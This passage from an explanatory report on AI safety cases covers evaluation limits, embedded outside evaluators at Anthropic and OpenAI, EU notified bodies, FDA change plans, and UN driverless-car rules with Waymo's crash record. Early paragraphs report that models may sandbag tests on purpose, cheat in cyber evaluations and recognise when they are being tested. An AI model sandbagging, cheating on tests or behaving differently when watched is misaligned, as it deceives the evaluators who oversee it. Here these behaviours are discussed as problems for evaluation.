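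Standard tests limit how much computing an agent can use, and this affects results enough to matter in practice. UK AISI found that raising the limit changed the models' measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks they could solve and how fast AI seemed to be improving. Evaluators can raise the limit until the score stops rising, and give the model better tools and prompts. But a score that has levelled off shows only that these improvements have stopped helping, and someone may later find a better way to use the same model.

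A model could also do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. More computing power or a better prompt might not help then, and evaluators need separate methods to detect it.

The strongest test set-up suits a claim that a model can't do something harmful, but a claim that a product does its job reliably needs a test of the product as customers will use it, with its ordinary prompts, limits and safeguards. Results from a specially tuned version would make the product look better than it is.

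Tests can also overstate what a model can do. UK AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and an evaluator who doesn't notice the cheating may credit the model with a skill it hasn't shown. Set-up errors can have a similar effect. In December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), experts had reviewed the network's security design, and nobody had deliberately planted a way in. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, the fastest in 5 hours and 18 minutes. But AISI disclosed that a set-up error had given the model extra access to the network. The model's safeguards were also off, and no security team was defending the network.

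If the attempts were independent, 12 successes out of 12 support a success rate above 78 per cent, but only for attacks that begin with the extra access. The result is still a serious warning, because real attackers sometimes start with stolen access. To find out how often the model would succeed from the starting point the institute intended, evaluators would have to correct the error and run the test again.

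## Who checks the evidence, before and after release?

The set-up error in the Zero Energy test is public because the institute that made the error disclosed it. A developer testing its own product might not notice such an error, and would have commercial reasons not to disclose it. A safety case for an AI system therefore usually needs an outsider to check the evidence before release. Someone also has to keep checking after release, because the system, its users and its surroundings all change.

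### What an outside evaluator needs

An evaluator who can only send questions to a finished model sees roughly what a customer sees. With the logs, the evaluator can also check whether the developer's scorer missed failures, or whether the model showed signs of treating the task as a test. Some tasks should be new to the developer, to avoid contamination. Evaluators also have to understand the subject and how tests go wrong. They need the freedom to publish as well, because otherwise the company can release only the favourable reports.

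Independence is harder to define. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) excludes evaluators who hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally, but even an evaluator who takes no money from the company depends on it for access.

Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is too late. First, developers use new models internally long before they sell them, so harm may occur before the evaluation. Second, much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. Third, the model may recognise that it is being tested. These objections are strongest for the most capable general-purpose models, while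 for a stop-sign detector the final version is the right thing to test.

Other people must also be able to repeat the tests. Inspect, free software that the UK AI Security Institute released in 2024, makes this easier. An evaluator supplies a set of tasks, a procedure for having the model attempt them and a scorer, and the software logs each message and action. A second evaluator can then run the same test on another model, or read the log to see why an attempt failed. Shared software makes a test easier to check, but a test with unrealistic tasks or wrong reference answers will give the same misleading result every time.

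### Notified bodies and European standards

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of most stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, assess their own compliance. Outside checks are more common when AI is part of a product that already needs them, such as a medical device or an industrial machine. National authorities approve organisations, often private companies, to do these checks as **notified bodies**.

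*The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* (Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure for a machine-learning component that keeps a machine safe, such as a camera that stops a robot when somebody comes near. The paper predates the July 2026 amendment to the AI Act. The notified body can examine a sample of the product, examine the individual machine, or assess the manufacturer's whole quality system. The AI Act adds a check of the technical documents and data sets. If these are not enough, the notified body can ask for more evidence or for access to the model, and the manufacturer may have to retrain the model.

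A manufacturer that follows a **harmonised standard** can expect an easier assessment, because the law presumes that its product meets the requirements the standard covers. In 2023, the European Commission asked the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to write such standards for the AI Act by April 2025. They missed that deadline, and the first draft, on quality management, went out for public comment in October 2025. Locherer and colleagues say that notified bodies still have no accepted, systematic way to assess AI like the one they have for conventional software. There may also be too few notified bodies for the work.

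The delay to the standards was a major reason for postponing the law. The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The EU's separate Machinery Regulation starts on 20 January 2027, so some manufacturers will need a notified body well before these AI Act duties apply.

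Even a complete set of standards would leave a gap, because presuming safety for those who follow the rules is close to the approach that safety cases replaced. Locherer and colleagues therefore want manufacturers to give the notified body a safety case as well, so that the body can examine each claim and its evidence separately without retesting the complete system.

### Evaluators inside the AI companies

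No notified body checks general-purpose models. Their developers have instead begun to let outside evaluators work inside the company, on terms the two sides negotiate. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it was giving employee-like access to staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that six METR staff are involved and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish, though it can require redactions.

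Developers can redact much of the evidence in an outside evaluator's report. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They interviewed about fifteen employees and took no payment apart from free use of the models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The evaluators could freely state their main conclusions about risk in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers.

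METR was allowed to disclose which important evidence it could and could not discuss, and it published this in a table. Readers therefore know how much they are taking on trust, though they still can't check the withheld evidence. Giving evaluators deeper access may make this problem worse. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered a pilot with four developers, and redactions hid nothing important to its conclusions apart from the cases it pointed out.

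OpenAI followed in November with four outside groups, named in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table compares their terms with METR's at Anthropic and those of a notified body.

| Evaluator | What it can examine | Limits on what it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| Notified body, for machinery | Documents and data sets; the model if necessary | Issues a certificate; the detailed assessment is normally confidential |
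| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools and information, with employee-like access | Anthropic can require redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training records and monitoring systems, over four months | OpenAI can ask for redactions; statements by staff need its confirmation or independent proof |
| METR at OpenAI | Models and records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
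| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected alignment tests and safety-case documents, over six weeks | Redactions; no results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models | Publishes some findings, but works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Only the notified body can stop a product from going on sale.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on each request for more access, but Transluce can report which requests OpenAI refused. The complete findings go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce cannot publish results about internal models. This is a serious restriction, because one of the main arguments for having evaluators inside a company is that harm can occur before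 release.

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce says its access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal chat. Employees can tell an evaluator what the documents leave out. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of evaluators but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's promise.

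OpenAI presents the programme as part of its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that AI companies signed in September 2026. The companies promised to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators". The "or" matters because an auditor compares a company with a standard, while an evaluator investigates how a system behaves. In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start before they have those standards to audit against.

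Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks auditing is premature for a more basic reason. Companies rarely make precise claims about the risk of losing control of AI, and nobody has a settled method for measuring that risk. Cotra wants the evidence to be public so that outside researchers can work out what good standards would be. Anthropic objects that some of the evidence would help malicious actors or reveal commercial secrets. This is a good reason to keep cyberattack methods secret, but a weaker one for withholding something like the number of failed tests.

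### Should developers supply their own evidence?

Most regulators already accept evidence from the company that wants approval. Drug companies pay for the trials of their drugs, and manufacturers write the safety cases for their machines. The developer has the data, knows the system best and should bear the cost. Outsourcing all the work is also risky, as the Nimrod safety case showed.

The objection is that the developer also chooses what to test and report. Suppose a model is unsafe, and each test has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly passing it. A developer that runs 20 independent tests has a 64 per cent chance of at least one pass. A report that describes only the passes could be accurate and still badly misleading.

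Outside review does find problems. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found a miscounted survey answer and judged the evidence inadequate, though it agreed with the conclusion. After seeing confidential material, METR also thought it plausible that later models had crossed one of Anthropic's warning thresholds.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. Some METR staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and METR works in a building that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR's published criticism suggests that the ties have not silenced it, but good conduct by METR can't answer the objection about revocable authority. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared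 embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors work for a regulator and the bank can't remove them.

A reasonable compromise is to let developers produce most of the evidence without letting them make all the choices about it. The developer and an evaluator would agree on the tests and acceptance criteria in advance. The evaluator would then receive the results of every run, including abandoned ones, repeat a sample of the runs and add some tests of its own. Somebody with the legal power to refuse the product would make the final decision. The arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI include parts of this, but not the legal power to refuse a product.

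### Keeping a safety case valid after release

The first step is to give each important claim in the safety case its own warning signal, which Locherer and colleagues call a **safety performance indicator**. It shows whether that claim still holds, unlike an ordinary performance measure such as the share of people that a robot's camera detects. In their example, the alarm goes off if the system misses a person in five video frames in a row.

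The threshold should come from the hazard. At 30 frames per second, five frames take a sixth of a second, and a robot arm moving at 2 metres per second travels 33 centimetres in that time. If the arm must stop within 20 centimetres for the safety case to hold, five frames is too many.

The operator also needs a way to know when the camera has missed someone. If the camera detects a person, loses them for five frames and then finds them again, software can identify the gap. If it never detects the person, only another source, such as a laser scanner or an injury report, will reveal the failure. Many AI products have the same problem. For example, a hospital may not discover that software missed a tumour until the patient comes back a year later.

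The next step is to look for **drift**, a gradual change in the system's inputs or performance. Detecting drift by counting errors can be slow. Suppose the makers of a cancer detector claim that it misses 5 per cent of cancers, and a hospital confirms 100 cancers a year. The hospital investigates if the software misses ten or more in a year, because that would happen by chance less than 3 per cent of the time if the claim were true. If the miss rate doubles to 10 per cent, the hospital still has only a 55 per cent chance of noticing within a year.

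Pooling results from many hospitals would speed this up. Operators can also watch the inputs, which they see immediately. A new type of scanner or a sudden rise in the average age of patients is a reason to test the software again, even if nobody has found an error. A change in the inputs doesn't prove performance has got worse, and performance can get worse without one.

People outside the company also need to hear about serious failures. Once the AI Act's high-risk duties apply, developers will generally have 15 days to report a serious incident to the authorities, and 10 if somebody has died. Driverless-car companies have separate reporting duties. For general-purpose models, much of the reporting is voluntary. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* came with six reports of unexpected or worrying behaviour from the previous six months. The reports are useful, but a regulator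 can't get a reliable count of incidents from a company that investigates itself and decides what to publish.

An incident report is most useful when it identifies the claim that failed. If a robot hits someone in conditions that the safety case covers, the claim or its evidence was wrong. If the collision happens outside the operating domain, the detector may have worked as claimed, and investigators need to find out why the robot was running there.

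The last step is to test again after a change. This requires a record of which version produced each piece of evidence and which claims depend on it. A new warning label may affect one branch of the case, while retraining the model may affect nearly all of them.

### Changes that a regulator approves in advance

Repeating the whole approval process for every update would discourage manufacturers from fixing their products. In 2022, the US Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the power to approve some changes to medical devices in advance. The manufacturer submits a **predetermined change control plan** with its application for the device. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes in it without a new application.

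FDA guidance for AI devices, finalised in December 2024, divides a plan into three parts. The example below uses an imaginary program that looks for bleeding in brain scans.

| Part of the plan | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | A limited list of specific changes that the manufacturer can test | Retrain on scans from more hospitals; accept images from a second brand of scanner |
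| Modification protocol | How the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, evaluate and release each change | Test on 1,000 unseen scans; find at least 95 per cent of bleeds with each brand of scanner |
| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination | Training on the new scanner might make the program worse at finding small bleeds with the old one |

To release an update, the manufacturer follows the protocol. If the new version passes, the manufacturer records the results, updates the instructions for users and releases the update. If it fails, the old version stays in use. A change outside the plan, such as using the program on children when the original approval covered only adults, would normally need a new application.

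A plan with poorly chosen acceptance criteria can still let performance decline. If each version may be up to one percentage point worse than the one before, the program's detection rate could fall from 95 to 85 per cent over ten updates, even though every update passed. Comparing each version with the one that the FDA originally reviewed prevents this, and the FDA asks for a comparison with the unmodified device in its guidance on impact assessments.

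Scores on a test set also become less trustworthy with reuse, because the developers learn something about the test each time they see the results and adjust the model. A long-running plan needs a supply of new cases or an outside evaluator who keeps the answers private.

The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for systems that continue to learn after release. Changes that the developer specified and documented at the original assessment don't count as substantial modifications, so they don't require a new assessment.

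### When the supplier changes the model

Change control plans assume that the manufacturer controls the changes. That isn't so when a product runs on another company's general-purpose model.

A company might sell software that summarises patients' records using another company's model. The supplier then releases a new model that is better on average but leaves out drug allergies more often. The company couldn't have described this change in a plan beforehand, because it didn't know what the supplier would do. It could have written "replace the model with the next version if it passes our tests", but the FDA wants specific modifications, and the next version could differ in almost any way.

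The company's best protection is a contract that requires the supplier to keep a fixed version available and give notice before withdrawing it. The company can then run the new version alongside the old one on real records and compare their summaries, without showing doctors the new version's. The contract should also cover the supplier's hidden instructions and filters, because changes to these can alter the product's behaviour even when the model stays the same.

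Daily checks can catch changes that the supplier doesn't announce. If the company gives the model 299 fixed test records every night, it has a 95 per cent chance of catching a model that has started to fail on 1 record in 100, provided the failures are independent. But one night without failures is far too little evidence to support a claim about much rarer failures.

A company could also run an open-weight model, whose files it can download and keep. Nobody else can then change the model, but the company has to find and fix any faults itself. Either way, a company that doesn't know what has changed in a new version may need to repeat most of its tests.

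### Safety cases that update with live data

Lee and colleagues propose three connected software tools to do more of this work. Developers would use a builder to import new test and monitoring results and produce an updated safety case for each version. A government body or an accredited outsider would use a validator to check that the case was complete and the evidence authentic. A registry would store the approved versions so regulators could compare systems and trace changes.

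Suppose one claim is that the robot's camera misses fewer than 1 person in 10,000. The software counts confirmed misses and marks the claim as unsupported if the count is too high for the claim to be credible. It then marks every broader claim that depends on this one, up to the claim that the robot is safe to use.

For this to work, the claims need numerical limits, and each piece of evidence needs a date and a version. The operator has to learn about failures soon enough to count them, and suppliers have to give notice of their updates. Somebody must have a duty to restrict or stop the system when an important claim fails, because a dashboard warning alone doesn't protect anyone. The developer must not be able to relax a limit without the regulator's agreement.

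It would be sensible to let software withdraw claims more readily than restore them. Withdrawing a claim by mistake usually leads to an unnecessary investigation or some lost service, but restoring one by mistake may expose people to a danger described in the safety case as under control. A person should therefore review the evidence before an important claim is restored.

Live data also covers only what somebody thought to measure. The insulin pump's safety case left out allergic reactions, and monitoring blood sugar would never have revealed them. Someone still has to read complaints and incident reports to look for hazards that have no indicator yet.

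## What does the safety case for a driverless car contain?

Safety cases for AI are most developed in driving, both in law and in practice. In June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted rules that make a safety case the main part of approving driverless cars. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has published its own method and several years of crash data, so we can check such a case against results on real roads.

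### The UN rules of June 2026

The forum adopted the rules on 24 June, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules are two texts with a shared technical basis. UN Regulation No. 185 is for places such as the EU and Japan, where an authority must approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for a wider group that includes the United States, China and Canada. Both cover systems that do all the driving within a stated operating domain, even if a person has to take over at its limits. Neither covers systems that only assist a human driver.

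| Part of the rules | What the manufacturer must do | What the authority does |
|---|---|---|
| Safety management system | Manage risk over the system's whole life, including staff training and suppliers | Audits the system |
| Safety case | Set out claims, arguments and evidence that the car poses no unreasonable risk | Assesses whether the evidence supports the claims |
| Testing | Use simulation, test tracks and real roads | Checks that the test environments are credible, and may run confirmatory tests |
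| In-service monitoring | Report serious events quickly and wider trends periodically | Uses the reports to oversee cars on the road |
| Data storage | Fit a recorder for safety-relevant data | Can get access to the data |

A manufacturer that claims its car can drive safely through motorway roadworks has to explain how it found relevant scenarios and chose which to test. The rules distinguish nominal, critical and failure situations. A correctly signed lane closure is nominal, a worker stepping into the open lane is critical, and a camera failing as the lane ends is a failure situation.

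The safety case also has to set targets. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes a paragraph of No. 185 that requires the "methodology, metrics, and targets used to determine reasonable ODD [operational design domain] coverage". A manufacturer might list 200 layouts of roadworks and aim to test 190 of them. An assessor should then ask about the other ten, because the manufacturer could meet this 95 per cent target without testing the most dangerous layouts.

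Miles driven are evidence under the regulation, because driving on real roads is one of the three required kinds of testing. But total mileage is weak evidence without a record of the conditions in which the car drove the miles. Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, goes too far when it says that miles driven are not evidence.

Confirmatory tests check the manufacturer's results. Under the global text, each country can choose whether to run them. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that authorities may also ask for demonstrations, audits or more testing before accepting a claim.

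### When and where the rules apply

No. 185 is not yet in force. In a notice dated 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave the countries in the 1958 vehicle agreement six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* said the new rules were expected to take effect within about a month of the vote, but the legal procedure takes longer. A country that objects, or gives notice that it won't apply the regulation yet, is not bound by it.

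Countries that do apply No. 185 recognise one another's approvals. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) expects the EU to add the regulation to its approval system soon. The EU already has its own 2022 regulation for fully automated vehicles. A previous section described that regulation's annex on simulators.

The global technical regulation is not directly binding. According to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, each country in the separate 1998 agreement is expected to start a process for adopting some or all of it, and to explain in writing if it can't. NHTSA has so far chosen the softer option of revising its voluntary guidance, last published in 2017, and its list of possible chapters includes safety cases. Comments are open until at least July 2027, so the federal government is unlikely to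 require American robotaxi companies to submit safety cases soon.

China's representative told a UN working party that the country's rules would build on the global text and add more detailed provisions, according to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

### Should the rules set numerical limits?

The Japanese official who helped lead the drafting told the forum that the new rules depend less on strict test methods and pass marks than on the management system, the safety case and monitoring. The rules' central criterion is that the car must perform "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver", but they include no method for measuring that level.

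Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs would let the manufacturer choose how to compare its car with human drivers. One company might compare its crash rate with data on human drivers, while another might compare its car's reactions with a model of how a good driver behaves. The draft doesn't treat either approach as better. A car could pass one comparison and fail the other, for example by braking as promptly as a good driver but getting into more situations that require hard braking.

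When NHTSA asked for comments in early 2026, a consumer group and the car industry both objected to this vagueness. Consumer Reports (2026) said the comparison with a hypothetical driver is not enough without objective criteria by which manufacturers can certify their cars and the regulator can check them. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents most companies that sell cars in the US, said nobody can currently quantify the comparison. It quoted NHTSA's admission that the data, methods and metrics for such standards "do not yet exist".

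Consumer Reports wants enforceable standards and an independent assessment of each safety case. It warns that otherwise the manufacturer alone would decide whether its car was safe enough, and the safety case would become a documentation exercise. In its December 2024 survey, 68 per cent of American adults wanted stricter safety standards for autonomous vehicles than for ordinary ones.

The Alliance supported the adoption of the global text but wants a weaker version in American law. US manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and federal vehicle standards must be objective and measurable. The Alliance argues that a duty to test "sufficient" scenarios has no end, and that a flat ban on causing collisions doesn't account for hidden sensors and the physics of braking. It would prefer to rely for now on the absence of unreasonable risk, although that criterion is no easier to measure. The Alliance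 also opposes a review by the authority before cars go on the road, so its proposals would mainly leave more of the judgement to the manufacturer.

Lawmakers have good reasons not to set a single crash rate in law. A limit suited to a motorway shuttle may be wrong for a taxi in a crowded city, and manufacturers could tune their cars to a fixed test. The RAND calculations showed that a limit on deaths strict enough to satisfy the public would be practically impossible to check before release.

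But leaving out numbers makes the assessors' job much harder, and the Alliance says no country has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth the text expects. If so, mutual recognition makes the problem worse, because a manufacturer could get a weak case approved by the least demanding authority and then sell its cars in every country that applies the regulation.

Manufacturers and authorities could instead agree on limits for each car before testing, and publish them. Regulators could also write some limits into the rules now. An older UN regulation on automated lane-keeping sets specific following distances alongside its general requirements, as *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) explains. Each test can show whether a car meets the specific requirements, but the manufacturer has to argue that it meets the general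 ones.

Warning signs before a crash may provide more such limits. European Commission research, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), used recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This score is high enough for a useful alarm, but driverless cars may follow other vehicles at different distances than human drivers do, so a limit based on human driving would need checking on driverless fleets.

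The drafters are still working on other gaps. In October 2026, Britain listed requirements in No. 185 that have no corresponding check in the assessment section. Japan raised the problem of cars in which a single AI model does everything from interpreting camera images to choosing what to do. Investigators may be unable to reproduce or explain such a car's mistakes, which would weaken any argument that a fault has been found and fixed.

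### Waymo's method

American companies had models for a safety case before the UN rules existed. UL 4600, a voluntary US standard first published in 2020, lists the subjects that a case for an autonomous vehicle should cover and calls for an independent assessment. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University, who led the drafting, designed it to check whether a company's argument is complete. Like the UN rules, the standard does not set an acceptable crash rate.

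Waymo set out its own approach in *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò and colleagues, 2023). The top claim is the absence of unreasonable risk, and the hazards beneath it fall into three layers:

- Architectural hazards come from the design of the hardware and software, such as a computer failure that leaves the car without working brakes.
- Behavioural hazards arise when everything works as built but the car drives badly, for instance by turning across a cyclist's path.
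- Operational hazards come from running the service. A car might stop where it blocks a fire engine, or a passenger might get out into traffic.

Before a release, the company has to predict the remaining risk. Afterwards it compares the prediction with what happens on the road and updates the safety case. Waymo also reviews the case, checking whether each argument supports its claim and each piece of evidence is trustworthy.

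A later Waymo paper, *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò and colleagues, 2025), describes the criteria for approving new software. The table paraphrases some of them.

| Criterion | Question about the new software |
|---|---|
| System safety and cybersecurity | Have engineers dealt with known faults and possible attacks? |
| Collision avoidance testing | Does the car avoid a crash when another road user creates a sudden conflict? |
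| Predicted collision risk | How many crashes, and how severe, should the company expect across the fleet? |
| Rules of the road | Does the car obey traffic law? |
| Vulnerable road users | Does it behave safely around pedestrians and cyclists? |
| Impeded progress | How often does it get stuck or obstruct traffic? |
| Field safety | Can the company detect and correct problems after release? |

The list is useful because a car can do well on one criterion and badly on another. For example, an overly cautious car may rarely hit anything but often block the road. Waymo has not published its pass marks or its complete safety case, so outsiders can assess the criteria but not whether the car's results were good enough.

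For collision avoidance, Waymo has published a version of the competent and careful driver, a reference model of an imaginary human who is never impaired and always has their eyes on the conflict. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2022), in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, reconstructed fatal crashes in simulation and replaced the driver who had to respond to another's mistake with either the reference model or Waymo's system. The reference model avoided 62.5 per cent of the crashes, and Waymo's system avoided 75 per cent.

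This is a much more demanding benchmark than the average driver. But there were only 16 simulated conflicts, so the percentages correspond to 10 and 12 crashes avoided, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The result also depends on how well the simulator represents the car and its sensors.

### The crash record

Crash data from the road avoids the simulator problem. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to the end of June. Its cars were in 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers would have been.

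The meaning of "comparable" matters a great deal here. Waymo's staff explained their method in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025). The human figures came from police reports on crashes of passenger vehicles in the areas where Waymo operated, on surface streets rather than freeways. The researchers made two main adjustments:

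- They gave more weight to the parts of each area where Waymo's cars drove most. Robotaxis spend a lot of time in busy city centres, where human drivers crash more often per mile.
- They raised the human figure for injury crashes to allow for those that nobody reports to the police, an estimated 32 per cent of the total.

Waymo counts a crash whoever caused it, so the comparison doesn't depend on deciding who was at fault.

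The second adjustment favours Waymo, but the result does not depend on it. If the 82 per cent figure includes the same correction, removing it would still leave about 74 per cent fewer injury crashes:

```
Waymo's rate as a share of the corrected human rate:  1 − 0.82 = 0.18
share of injury crashes that police reports include:  1 − 0.32 = 0.68

without the correction:  0.18 / 0.68 ≈ 0.26,  or 74 per cent fewer
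```

Chance is also an unlikely explanation. At the national rate in RAND's figures, human drivers would have caused about 200 reported injuries over 270 million miles.

A more serious objection is that the human average includes drunk drivers and old cars. A study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re partly answers this by comparing insurance claims. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers in general, and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of recent models with modern safety features. The age of the cars therefore explains little of the difference, but the study did not compare Waymo with sober, attentive drivers alone.

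Waymo's own staff chose the benchmark and the adjustments. Outsiders can check much of the work because the company has to report crashes to NHTSA and also publishes its own data. How the risk varies between software versions is harder to check. The 270 million miles combine many versions, so the average could hide a recent version that is less safe.

The record is nonetheless strong evidence that Waymo's service has caused far fewer injuries on city streets than human drivers would have, and few AI systems have operational evidence this good.

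### What the mileage cannot show about deaths

RAND used a human death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. At that rate, we would expect about three deaths in 270 million miles, which is too few for a firm comparison. The table shows the highest death rate that the mileage would not rule out with 95 per cent confidence.

| Deaths in 270 million miles | Upper limit per 100 million miles | Compared with the human rate of 1.09 |
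|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | About the same |
| 1 | 1.8 | 1.6 times as high |
| 2 | 2.3 | 2.1 times as high |

The real count is above zero if it includes every fatal crash in which a Waymo car was present. At least two happened in 2025, one in San Francisco and one in Tempe, Arizona. In both, another vehicle ran into the Waymo from behind or into a line of stopped traffic that included it. Counting these crashes is consistent with Waymo's rule for injuries, but the human benchmark then has to count every car in a fatal crash too, which raises it above 1.09. Leaving them out would require judging fault for human drivers as well.

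The data on deaths doesn't suggest that Waymo's cars are more deadly than human drivers. It is compatible with a large reduction in deaths, but also with no reduction. If deaths had fallen by the same 82 per cent as injury crashes, the fleet would average about one death every 510 million miles, and it hasn't driven that far.

The rate of serious injuries is the best available substitute for the death rate. In the analysis of 56.7 million miles, Kusano and colleagues found 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse. This makes a higher death rate less plausible, but it does not rule out a rare and deadly failure, such as driving at speed into a crew of road workers.

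### The freeway ban

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). That month, a Waymo also tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety".

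The incidents reported in *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) involved no injuries or collisions, as Waymo pointed out to ABC News. A count of crashes would therefore not include them, but they are evidence of a serious hazard.

The repetition was worse for Waymo than the incident itself. Waymo had paused freeway driving in several cities in May to improve how its cars respond to roadworks, and the DMV said that the November incursion happened "despite prior restrictions and corrective actions". The defeater therefore applies both to the claim that the cars can recognise a closed freeway and to the claim that the company's correction had worked. The second failure also casts some doubt on Waymo's process for deciding that a problem is fixed, which other parts of the safety case rely on.

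Waymo then stopped using freeways throughout the US but continued its service on surface streets. It had driven on freeways in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). In safety case terms, the company removed freeways from the operating domain and kept its claims about the rest.

That is reasonable as long as Waymo explains in the case why the fault does not matter on the remaining roads. City streets also have roadworks and police officers directing traffic. Waymo could argue that its cars drive more slowly there and have more time to stop, and it has hundreds of millions of miles of experience to support this. But the crash record is not enough, for the same reason that it gave no warning of the freeway problem. Waymo also needs to count how often its cars enter closed streets or ignore police officers, and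 how often they handle such situations correctly.

Recalls can affect more of the case than a ban on one type of road. Carscoops reported in late November that Waymo had issued two safety recalls on the same day, and by the end of the month one of them still had no fix. A fault in shared hardware or software is present on every road the car uses, so the company has to work out how it affects every claim that depends on that part. A recall doesn't automatically defeat the top claim, since the risk may be small or the company may be able to limit it until a fix is ready. But without a fix, the case needs a specific argument for keeping the cars in service.

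The tree below reconstructs the main branches of the argument as of the start of December 2026. It is based on public evidence and is not Waymo's own safety case.

```
CLAIM: Waymo's driverless service poses no unreasonable risk
       in its operating domain
|
+-- CLAIM: On city streets, it causes fewer injuries than
|   comparable human drivers
|      EVIDENCE: 270 million miles, 82% fewer injury crashes
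|      STATUS: well supported
|
+-- CLAIM: It causes no more deaths than human drivers
|      EVIDENCE: the same miles; fewer serious injuries
|      STATUS: plausible, but too few miles to show it
|
+-- CLAIM: It responds safely to roadworks and police on freeways
|      DEFEATER: the November incidents, after a correction in May
|      STATUS: defeated; freeways removed from the domain
|
+-- CLAIM: It responds safely to roadworks and police on streets
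|      EVIDENCE NEEDED: failures per closure or police stop met
|      STATUS: open to doubt because of the freeway incidents
|
+-- CLAIM: The company finds faults and corrects them
       EVIDENCE: freeway pause, recalls
       DEFEATER: the correction in May did not work
       STATUS: needs new evidence
```

To return to California's freeways, Waymo has to give the DMV sufficient evidence that its cars can detect and respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. ABC News does not report a numerical limit. If Waymo and the DMV agreed that a car should enter no more than one closure in 1,000, the company would need about 3,000 independent encounters without a failure. Most would have to be staged or simulated, with varied layouts, lighting and signs. Sending 3,000 cars past the same row of cones would provide little more evidence than sending one, because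 they could all make the same mistake, as three cars did on Route 101.

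## What would a safety case for a medical language model look like?

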